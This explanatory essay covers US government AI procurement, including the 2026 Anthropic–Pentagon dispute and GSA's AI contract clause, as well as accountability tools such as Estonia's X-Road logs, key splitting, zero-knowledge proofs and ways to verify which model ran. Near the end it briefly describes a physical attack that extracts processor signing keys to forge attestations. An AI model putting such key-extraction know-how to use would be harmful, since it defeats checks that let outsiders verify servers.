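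A government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying with subsidies it had already awarded. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the shares give it little formal control. But managers may find it hard to ignore an informal request from a shareholder that also regulates them.

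In June 2026 the government used two stronger tools. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it creates one in practice.

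In June, a single department took an AI company's best products off the market for nineteen days without a new law from Congress. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies already dominate the American state. Other companies would probably now hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request.

However, the government's power over its suppliers gives the public no power over how officials use it. In early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders could not check what officials had asked for during those 30 days, or whether a company had changed a model to please them.

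### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 a new Pentagon strategy called for models that were available for "any lawful use" and free of suppliers' usage policies. The following month, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept those conditions.

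The Pentagon's spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to having to ask a company for permission. In its view, Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and commanders cannot plan an operation around how a supplier interprets its own terms of service. The Pentagon also feared that a company that disapproved of an operation might alter or disable its model partway through.

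Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the military, not private companies, should make military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with records agencies buy from data brokers. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

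The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei also pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

After Anthropic refused the terms, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps it out of Pentagon contracts and can stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

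The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. War with Iran began the next day, and the military's Maven targeting system was reportedly still running Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). This is a strong example of lock-in, since the buyer was using a product in a war after declaring its maker a security risk.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by citing existing law. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept some limits in a contract, and objected more to a supplier having final authority to interpret them.

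The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

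An Anthropic executive had told the California court that the company cannot switch off or alter Claude once the military is running it. Even if that is wrong, the appeals court's reasoning applies to any company that trains a model and supplies its updates, because that company has some influence over how the model behaves. OpenAI and Google do both. The reasoning applies only to Anthropic if its public disagreement with the Pentagon made it more likely to abuse that influence, but treating the company differently on that basis comes close to the retaliation that the California court found.

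Meanwhile, civilian agencies went back to buying Claude. GSA agreed its October discount a month after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

### A supplier's refusal as a check

One reasonable principle in the dispute is that an elected government should not be subject to a vendor's policy. People who like Anthropic's limits might object to a supplier that refused to help enforce pollution law.

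A vendor's refusal may also be the only outside check on how a government uses an AI model. If a surveillance programme is secret, nobody outside the government can sue over it or vote against it. "Any lawful use" then means any use that the government's own lawyers approve.

In practice this check is weak, because a government needs only one willing supplier. If *k* companies could do the job and each independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that the government finds nobody is:

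*r*ᵏ

If each capable company independently refuses the government 80% of the time, having four such companies instead of one cuts the chance that the government is blocked from 80% to 41%. OpenAI's quick agreement suggests that the real figure is lower still, since each company knows that a rival may take the contract.

Competition and easy switching protect a government from lock-in, but they also make it easier for the government to replace a supplier that objects. A government that depends on one supplier has to take that supplier's refusals seriously, even when they are unreasonable.

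A government can let a company decline a job without violating either principle. Punishing the company for declining is harder to defend, because it warns every other supplier not to object. Only a legislature can set a limit that applies no matter which company wins the contract, such as a ban on one use or a requirement that AI systems follow the law.

### Three versions of one contract clause

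The White House budget office already had rules on buying AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 directs agencies to guard against vendor lock-in when they sign contracts, and the accompanying M-25-21 requires them to assess the impact of high-impact systems. A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out Trump's order against "woke AI". These memoranda instruct agencies but do not bind companies, so their requirements had to be written into contracts.

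GSA's first attempt came in March 2026, just after the order against Anthropic. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also included a rule that the system "must not refuse" a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies, though the supplier would not have had to retrain the model. These terms would have extended the Pentagon's position to civilian agencies.

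The March draft also required "eyes off" handling, which would have barred a supplier's staff from looking at government data except when necessary to run the service or respond to an incident. This is a sensible privacy rule, but a supplier that cannot see how an agency uses its model can enforce a usage policy only by building refusals into the system, and the draft banned refusals based on policy. Together, the two terms would have left a supplier's usage policy with almost no effect.

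Tillipman argued that the ban on refusals could also make answers worse. Suppliers often block medical or legal questions because they do not trust the model to answer them reliably. The draft separately required truthful answers, so a supplier could break the contract whether it kept these blocks or removed them. The draft did not settle who would be liable if an agency relied on a confident but wrong answer.

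GSA published a second draft of its proposed AI contract clause on 17 June and took comments until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The draft limited the licence to the contract's purposes and the product's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). On a natural reading, an agency that bought a model under these terms would get one that refuses the same requests as the commercial version.

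Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the suppliers that still had serious objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

The third version took effect on 19 October 2026. The drafts changed most in these respects:

| | March | June | October |
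|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All AI systems | Language models that process government data, but not those in common commercial products | Language models the government buys, including those in document and productivity tools |
| Political content | No favouring "ideological dogmas", with diversity policies as the example | The same rule without the example | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
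| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after a written warning | At most 25% of the order |
| "Government usage context" | Undefined | Undefined | Defined |

### What the October clause requires

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) mentions no ban on refusals in its summary. However, the GSA's AI contract clause overrides any conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Some usage limits may still apply, because a supplier's rule against surveillance does not obviously conflict with a clause about protecting data. But a limit that appears only in a supplier's online policy could be overridden, so a supplier that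 cares about one would do better to negotiate it into the order.

The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety on the system as its employees use it, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools. Testing the system in use is helpful because a model may behave differently in an agency's software than in the supplier's demonstration.

They can also cover "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that this could become a pretext for excluding suppliers whose answers officials dislike (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording still leaves some room for political misuse, but less than the drafts did.

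Suppliers must report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful within seven days of identifying it. A supplier that takes 60 days to notice the change can therefore report it after 67 days and still comply. Before replacing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava notes that a contractor reselling another company's model has a weaker duty. It must pass on news of the model's retirement within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor.

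The government can suspend a model at any time. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete government data, including customised models and backups, and document the deletion.

Deleting the supplier's copies of an agency's data does not help the agency move to another supplier. The March draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats, with enough structure to rebuild it in another system. That requirement would have covered the New York police's complaint against Palantir. Neither Will nor Zava mentions such a duty in the October version, so an agency should make sure its own contract includes one.

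### Tillipman's criticisms

Tillipman supported many of GSA's aims. She thinks a government should insist on testing what it buys, limiting what suppliers do with its data and being able to leave a supplier. She objected mainly that the March draft went beyond these protections and dictated how companies build and run their products.

She also thought the clause put responsibility on the wrong firms. A small company selling a document tool built on Claude would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance, which it has no practical way to check. If it got this wrong, it could have faced triple damages under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Large suppliers can employ lawyers to manage that risk, so the clause might have driven away the smaller competitors that make lock-in less likely.

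The June draft tried to fix this by assigning duties to four types of company. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that its requirements would still have reached developers with no direct government contract. The October version drops the four types and passes duties down to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible but only has to make best efforts to vet those subcontractors.

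Tillipman's criticism of the June draft concerned "government usage context", the information a supplier can gather from how officials use a model. An agency's prompts may stay private while the supplier still sees that one office has suddenly tripled its use of a translation feature. *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026) proposes testing whether a record exists because the government used the system, and whether it reveals how the government works, either alone or combined with other records.

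GSA adopted a definition very close to this one, but it does not solve another problem she raised. The supplier sorts the records first, inside its own systems. Under the June draft, the supplier did not have to record how it classified them, which makes it hard for an agency to learn of a classification and challenge it.

Tillipman also argues that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation because they lack its public deliberation, accountability and permanence. The October clause supports her point about permanence, since GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking, and can rescind it. But GSA took two rounds of public comments and changed the text in response, giving the public more input than it has in most software purchases.

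### Buying software as making policy

Government buyers usually treat software as a product, like office furniture. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that this is a mistake when the software helps to make decisions. A system that scores families for risk of child abuse needs a threshold above which a social worker visits. A lower threshold finds more children in danger but also sends social workers to more innocent families. An agency that set the threshold by regulation would normally have to publish it, explain it and invite comments. If the threshold is a default setting in purchased software, the agency may never realise that it has made a choice.

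Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to identify these choices, bring in people with the technical skill to understand them, and put the important ones through a public process. They also want systems that show officials where the value judgments are and let them question the output while they work.

Public comment would be too slow to cover every new model. The air pollution standard that Caputo describes took three years to revise, while a supplier may replace a model with two months' notice. But the choices that do the most damage change much less often. Robodebt's use of averaged income lasted for years, and the public could have debated it without knowing anything about the software.

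City governments can acquire AI with little scrutiny. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Nari Johnson, Elise Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities and found that a good deal of AI never goes through formal purchasing. It may be free, cost too little to trigger a review, or arrive as an update to software the city already has. Employees who asked suppliers for information about a system often struggled to get it. The sample is small, but the problem is probably common, since most cities have spending thresholds and old software.

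Better contract terms do not help residents or councillors who do not know that a contract exists. New Orleans is an extreme example. Its police began using Palantir software in 2012 to identify people likely to commit or suffer violence. Palantir provided the software free, so the deal did not need to go through the usual public purchasing process. When The Verge reported on the programme in 2018, key members of the city council had never heard of it. The mayor's office let the agreement lapse within weeks.

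Smaller buyers can gain some leverage by acting together. San José helped found the GovAI Coalition in 2023. The coalition gives local governments a standard form for suppliers to describe their systems and a standard agreement to attach to contracts. Suppliers will find the form harder to ignore when it comes from hundreds of possible customers than when it comes from one town.

### Which terms help people outside the agency

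Most of the terms in GSA's clause give rights to the agency, and a person contesting a decision normally cannot enforce them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that health clinics could not sue drug companies for overcharging them in breach of pricing agreements with the government, even though the agreements were meant to help the clinics. Someone wrongly refused a benefit would have even less chance of suing the supplier for failing to report a change in its model.

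Audit and testing rights can help outsiders if somebody publishes the results, but the March draft classed the government's tests and methods as government data, which the agency did not have to share even with the supplier. Tillipman accepted that publishing tests in full would let suppliers train their models to pass them, but she objected to basing serious decisions on secret criteria. In June, GSA agreed to tell a supplier why it had failed, but did not promise an explanation to a claimant whose case the same model had handled.

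The disclosure terms in the March draft had a similar gap. Suppliers had to give agencies documents on how a system makes decisions and on its known biases, which could later be valuable evidence in court. But agencies had to keep confidential documents secret unless a specific law required disclosure. Such a promise can strengthen the case for secrecy, because the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that agencies may withhold commercial information from freedom of information requests at least when the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

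Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public records requests to governments in 23 American states, asking about six kinds of predictive software. They report in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) that only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them both the algorithm and a detailed account of how its developers had built it. Some governments cited their suppliers' trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. Many did not have the documents, because they had never asked for them.

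Records are more promising. The October clause requires a summary of the steps a system recorded, the sources it retrieved and the people who reviewed its work. The clause states that this is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning, but a claimant who learned that the system had retrieved someone else's payslip would have a good argument without one. The agency has to retrieve the summary and hand it over before the contract ends, because the supplier must then delete government data. In the March draft, that data included the logs. The deletion term is meant to protect privacy, but it will also destroy the claimant's evidence if the agency has not copied the logs by then.

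Portability mainly helps the buyer, but it can also matter in a political contest. Campaigners might persuade a legislature that a benefits system is unfair. If the agency cannot move its files to another supplier, the current one can quote a price the agency cannot afford for any change, and the reform may fail whatever its merits. The right to suspend a system at any time also helps, because an agency that loses in court can stop using the software at once without breaking its contract.

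The European Union's model clauses for buying AI include some terms meant to help the people affected. Procurement specialists working with the European Commission published the clauses in 2023, building on terms that Amsterdam had written, and updated them in 2025 to fit the EU's AI Act. In the 2023 version for high-risk systems, a supplier must help the public body explain an individual decision to the person concerned, including the main factors and what different information would have changed the result. For example, a claimant who learns that a missing March payslip changed the result knows to send it with an appeal. The clauses also cover what a public body may publish about the system in a register.

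These clauses are voluntary, and a public body with little bargaining power may have to drop the ones its supplier dislikes. The supplier has to help with an explanation only if the public body asks, so an applicant must first persuade the office that rejected the application to make the request.

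## Separated data, access logs and cryptographic proof

Rejected applicants are in a weak position when they have to get their evidence from the office that rejected them. Some engineers and lawyers want government systems to produce that evidence automatically, or to prevent an agency from opening a file without outside approval. Estonia has run a national system partly along these lines since 2001. Most of the other designs are research prototypes, though a few seem to need few enough resources to be practical.

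### Bridges, code and constitutions

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner argued that a design can settle a political question without a vote. His best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways to Long Island's beaches. Winner believed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and thereby poor and Black New Yorkers. Bernward Joerges later objected that the rules already banned buses from the parkways, so the bridges may have excluded hardly anyone. In a less disputed example, Cyrus McCormick's Chicago factory installed moulding machines in the 1880s that made worse castings at a higher cost. They let McCormick replace the skilled workers who had organised a union, and he stopped using the machines once the union was gone.

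Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software can constrain people's behavior, as physical design does. A speed bump slows even drivers who don't fear a fine for speeding. Similarly, encryption stops an official without the key from reading confidential tax records, even if the official would ignore a memo forbidding it.

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, goes further. She argues that AI companies are writing a constitution by deciding who can use their systems and on what terms. She wants a different architecture that makes four promises:

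- Users must prove who they are before they can use the most dangerous capabilities.
- Operators can prove what their machines are running without reading what users do on them.
- Local institutions run the system together, so no single company controls it.
- Users can move to another provider and take their accumulated history with them.

The owner of software can often change it overnight, while people bound by a constitution usually find it hard to change. Stanger's own example is Facebook, which set up an Oversight Board for its decisions about content. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. A government agency that runs the log of its own searches has similar freedom.

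Design choices can last a long time because other people build on them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI rules often arrive after such choices have spread and become hard to undo. This is a good reason to build in checks early. The value of a check depends on what it proves and who can switch it off.

### One query through X-Road

Estonian agencies use software called X-Road to query one another's databases. Each agency keeps its own records and runs a gateway called a security server. Suppose a social worker in Tartu needs to confirm where an applicant lives:

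1. The social worker enters the applicant's identity code in the city's own system, which passes the question to the city's gateway.
2. The gateway signs the question with the city's secret key and sends it over an encrypted channel to the population register's gateway.
3. The register's gateway checks the signature, the city's membership of X-Road and the city's permission to ask this kind of question.
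4. The register returns the address, and its gateway signs the answer.
5. Both gateways save the signed messages. They regularly get a timestamp from an outside service, which proves that the messages existed by that time.

A central server gives the gateways a list of trusted members and certificates, according to X-Road's technical documentation. Data requests and responses do not pass through this server, so it does not build up a copy of everyone's records that an official could search or a thief could steal.

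*X-Road Logs Explained*, published by NIIS, the institute that develops X-Road, describes the log as evidence that neither side can deny. An auditor can retrieve a signed message by its query number, according to X-Road's *Signed Document Download and Verification Manual*. The signature no longer matches if someone has altered the message, and if one agency deletes its copy, the other should still have one. When a cryptographic method weakens, old logs that rely on it need new signatures to remain valid as evidence.

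The signature proves that the city asked the question, but not that the social worker had a good reason to ask it. It also does not prove which social worker asked, because the city's own software supplies the name.

X-Road, like the American SAVE system, queries records where they are stored. The main difference is that each data owner decides which queries to answer, and both sides keep a signed record. But X-Road makes permitted queries very easy. The government's promotional site, e-Estonia, reported almost 986 million requests in 2018, or about 750 per resident, although many did not concern a person.

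### What the citizen can see

Since 2017 Estonians have been able to use the Data Tracker on the state portal to see who looked at their records, when and for what purpose. If a doctor looks up a neighbour, for example, the neighbour can see the entry and complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. Plantera reports in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* that fines are typically no more than €100. Maarja Kirss of the Inspectorate thinks the tracker deters officials mainly because they know that the people whose records they open can see what they did.

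Plantera also overstates how much citizens can check by writing that they can review every access to a government database. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, the owner of each database has to build its own connection to the tracker. In November 2026 joining was still voluntary and the tracker covered 22 databases, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). An agency could therefore keep citizens from seeing its searches by not joining.

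The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, says the tracker has helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. Without a count of the cases it missed, nobody can say what share of abuse it catches.

Most people will rarely check the list of who has viewed their data, so somebody else should read the logs. In February 2023 the National Audit Office's *Database access management* reported on five Estonian databases, including criminal records and social benefits. All five kept logs, but nobody analysed them regularly. Staff waited for an incident, a complaint or another outside prompt before checking whether a search was justified. In the social services database, an official in one municipality could read cases about residents of another. The Social Insurance Board defended this as necessary for local authorities' work.

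### Two thousand bank statements

The most serious known abuse involved the enforcement register, which lets agencies ask banks about people's accounts. Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that agencies made tens of thousands of inquiries through it in just over a year and could get full transaction histories without the account holder's knowledge.

In July 2025, Ülle Madise, the Chancellor of Justice, who checks whether the state respects the constitution, announced that the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) had examined about 2,000 bank statements without legal authority, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. The FIU investigates money laundering, and the law allowed it to see only basic account information.

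The gateways could sign and deliver these requests because they check whether an agency has technical permission, and someone had given the FIU broader technical permission than the law allowed. Citizens could not have noticed, because the tracker did not cover the register. According to a bill paper from the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, the register only passed messages along and did not store their contents.

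In response, Pakosta suspended the FIU's access, and four parliamentary committees interrupted their summer recess for a joint session, according to ERR's *Reform MP*. The bank LHV said the FIU had unlawfully accessed its clients' statements 1,289 times since January 2020. Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access* reports that the bank gave notice of a claim for €247.5 million, about €192,000 per statement. LHV (2025) complained that nobody controlled how the state used its right of access.

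The government then made the tracker a condition of using the register. The tax authority and bailiffs connected by the deadline of 1 October 2026, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not. Three weeks later the justice ministry ordered the register's operator to cut them off, as Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies' access to enforcement register* (2026) describes. This is the best evidence for keeping data separate. The police could lose access because another ministry controlled the register. If they had held their own copy of the data, the ministry could not have cut them off from it.

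These checks also make it harder to investigate crime. By August 2026, the FIU had been unable to use the register against money laundering for more than a year. Its head, Matis Mäeker, said in Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026) that if someone defrauded a Finnish organisation and moved the money to Estonia, his staff could not tell Finland where it had gone. Mäeker was lobbying to regain these powers, but the problem is real because stolen money can leave an account within minutes.

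### Searches that people may not see

The Internal Security Service asked to regain access to the enforcement register. Its head argued that the law does not require the service to use the tracker for security work or for vetting people who handle state secrets, according to Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026). He also said the service had stopped using the register for criminal cases, where the tracker would have covered its searches.

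On 26 November the government approved a bill that would extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. Joining would be compulsory, according to the bill's explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (2026). But *When Police Searches Stay Hidden* (Teige, 2026) reports that authorities could temporarily hide a search if showing it might harm a criminal case or national security. Pakosta said people would be notified after the proceedings ended.

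A delay is reasonable, since a suspect who sees a police search can destroy evidence. But it also keeps citizens from checking the log when that would help most, for the searches most likely to damage their lives. Somebody independent needs to read the hidden entries. Estonia has started to do this for one agency. In October the National Audit Office began auditing the FIU's controls on its database searches, according to ERR's *Riigikontroll hakkab auditeerima RAB-i andmepäringuid* (2026).

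An agency's review of its own access to data is a weak check. In September 2025, Estonian police requested an ambulance crew's notes while deciding whether someone should keep a firearms licence. The national health data centre supplied the notes and did not admit until November 2026 that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis, according to *Estonia's Patient Privacy Breach* (Teige, 2026). *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026) reports that the police had reviewed their own access to sensitive data in the meantime and missed the case.

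### A key in three parts

A log records access after it happens. A stricter design encrypts the file and divides the key, so that no agency can open the file alone. Adi Shamir published a standard method for dividing a key in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

Suppose the key is 42, and any two of an agency, a court and the legislature's auditor should be able to recover it. The system picks a random number, say 17, and uses the line:

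*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x*

The agency gets *f*(1) = 59, the court gets *f*(2) = 76 and the auditor gets *f*(3) = 93. The system then deletes the key, 42, and the slope, 17. If the agency and the court combine their shares, they can see that the line rises by 17 at each step and calculate its value at zero, 59 − 17 = 42. The agency and the auditor see a rise of 34 over two steps and get the same answer. On its own, the agency knows only one point, and a line through one point can have any value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that one share gives no information about the key.

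Requiring all three shares would be safer against abuse, but one absent keyholder could then block urgent work. Suppose the court and the auditor each have a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing to an abusive request and a 10% chance of being unavailable for a proper one, independently of each other:

| Shares needed | Abusive request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 9.75% | 1% |
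| All three | 0.25% | 19% |

The two-of-three design also lets the court and the auditor open a file together without the agency, which helps if the agency is under investigation.

The keyholders have to be independent of one another. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government decrypt them with a court's permission. Two organisations, the standards institute NIST and a part of the Treasury, would each hold half of every chip's key. Both belonged to the executive branch, so the president was ultimately in charge of both halves.

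A court is more independent, but it may approve nearly everything. From 1979 to 2012, the secret court that authorises American foreign intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that this figure was misleading, because the court had made the government change about a quarter of applications over a recent three-month period. In nearly all of these cases, the judges heard only the government's side.

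Giving Congress's auditor a key could also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, and approving individual searches looks a lot like executive power. Giving the auditor a right to read the log would be legally safer.

Splitting the key also cannot protect a file after someone has opened it. Newer methods let keyholders each carry out part of the decryption without handing over their share of the key, so the agency needs their help for every file. But it can still copy each file it opens, and if it collected the data itself, it may have kept an unencrypted version from the start.

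### Proving that a decision followed the rule

Logs and keys don't show whether an agency applied the same rule to everyone. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to prove that it did, even when the rule has to stay secret.

Suppose a tax authority audits everyone whose deductions exceed 31% of income. If it published the rule, people would claim 30.9%. It can instead publish a cryptographic commitment before it looks at any tax returns:

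*c* = H(*R*, *r*)

Here *R* is the rule, *r* is a long random number and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly find a different rule that gives the same code, so the authority cannot quietly change its rule later. Without the random number, anyone could guess the rule by running the hundred whole-number percentages through H and seeing which one matched.

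The authority makes a second commitment, *d* = H(*x*, *s*), to each taxpayer's file *x*, using another random number *s*. It then announces its decision *y* and publishes a proof that it knows values for which:

H(*R*, *r*) = *c*, H(*x*, *s*) = *d* and *R*(*x*) = *y*

Anybody can check the proof without seeing the rule or the file, because it is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The authority would also give each taxpayer *x* and *s* for their own file, so that the taxpayer could recalculate *d* and check that the decision did not rest on somebody else's income.

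Many such proofs rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree *n* can agree at no more than *n* points. Software translates the rule into equations and combines them into two polynomials that are identical only if every step is correct. The checker compares them at one random point out of *p*, so a false proof passes with a probability of at most *n*/*p*. With a degree of one million and about 10⁷⁷ possible points, that is at most one in 10⁷¹. Extra random numbers hide the values that the comparison would otherwise reveal.

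Kroll and colleagues also discuss decisions that involve chance, such as the American diversity visa lottery. In 2011 the State Department told about 22,000 people that they had won, then cancelled the results because the program had drawn around 90% of the winners from the first two days of a month-long entry period. A commitment would stop officials from rerunning a lottery until a friend won, provided that they also use a public random number that appears only after the commitment. But it would not have fixed the 2011 fault, because the department could have committed to the faulty program and proved that it ran exactly as written. The department would also have needed to prove that every entry had the same chance.

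The agency can bypass this system by deciding some cases outside it. A law could prevent this by giving decisions no effect unless they come with a valid proof. The agency can also change the rule at any time by publishing a new commitment, but everyone can then see the date it changed.

A proof does not explain a decision to claimants, and someone who knows only that a secret rule selected them cannot argue that the rule is unfair. The court that struck down the Dutch SyRI system objected to this kind of secrecy. Kroll and colleagues expect an overseer, such as a court or an inspector, to see the rule in private and check that it matches the commitment, but this protects the public only if the overseer is willing to object to a bad rule.

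### Secret court orders that leave a trace

American judges regularly order companies to hand over customers' data and to keep quiet about it. Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge, estimated that federal magistrates issued more than 30,000 such secret orders in 2006, and many stay sealed for years because nobody remembers to unseal them. He suggested that courts publish a cover sheet with a few facts about each case.

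In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a cryptographic system for sealed court orders. A judge who signs an order posts a cryptographic commitment to it on a public ledger, with any details the court is willing to release, such as the date for unsealing it. The investigators post proof that their request to the company matches the order, and the company does the same for the data it hands over. The public cannot read the order but can see that it exists, and can complain if the unsealing date passes and the order is still sealed.

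The courts can also publish totals without revealing any one judge's figures. For example, three judges who have issued 4, 7 and 2 orders each split their number into random parts and send one part to each of three servers. The first might split 4 into 90, −50 and −36. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the three sums add up to 13. No server learns how many orders any judge issued, unless all three collude. Frankle and colleagues found that their prototype ran fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

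A company that gets an order can check the ledger for a matching entry and refuse to comply if there is none. This gives investigators a reason to use the system. The ledger does not cover surveillance that never goes to a judge or needs no company's help, such as buying location data from a broker.

### Which model ran

If a language model helped decide a case, a claimant may need to know which version it was. Suppliers replace models often, and a different model can give a different answer to the same file. Even the agency may not know which version it used. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's free Llama models and found that the output of 11 differed statistically from that of the versions Meta had released. Some suppliers may have compressed the model to save money.

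A supplier can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It is harder to prove that those weights produced a particular answer.

The most rigorous method is a zero-knowledge proof of the whole calculation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took a few seconds to check. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues cut the proving time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds.

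A fifteen-minute proof is far too slow for a chatbot but adds very little time to a benefits decision that takes weeks. If a suitable processor rents for $2 an hour, the proof costs about 50 cents. If proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours and $38. An agency could save most of this money by committing to the model, the file and the answer at the time of the decision, and generating a proof only when someone appeals.

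Secure hardware adds much less overhead. Some chips can hash the software they load and sign the result with a key that the manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. An outsider can then compare the hash with the one the supplier published. Stanger points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which already uses this kind of check for consumers. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processors reduced output by 4–8%.

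Anyone with physical access to a server may be able to forge its attestations. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that plugs into a server's memory and can extract the signing keys of Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, they could forge attestations. Because the device must be plugged in, a remote attacker cannot use this method, but a government agency with its own data centre can. Attestation is therefore better evidence about a distant supplier than about an agency checking itself, unless an outsider controls the building where the agency keeps its servers.

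A third option is to run the model again and compare the answers, but the same model often gives different answers to the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) ran one prompt through a large model 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different replies. The main cause was that the server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic. The researchers' rewritten software gave identical replies but took about 60% longer to run. Another method, *TOPLOC* (2025), tolerates small differences. It stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or word fragments, of the answer, and can detect a changed model or prompt.

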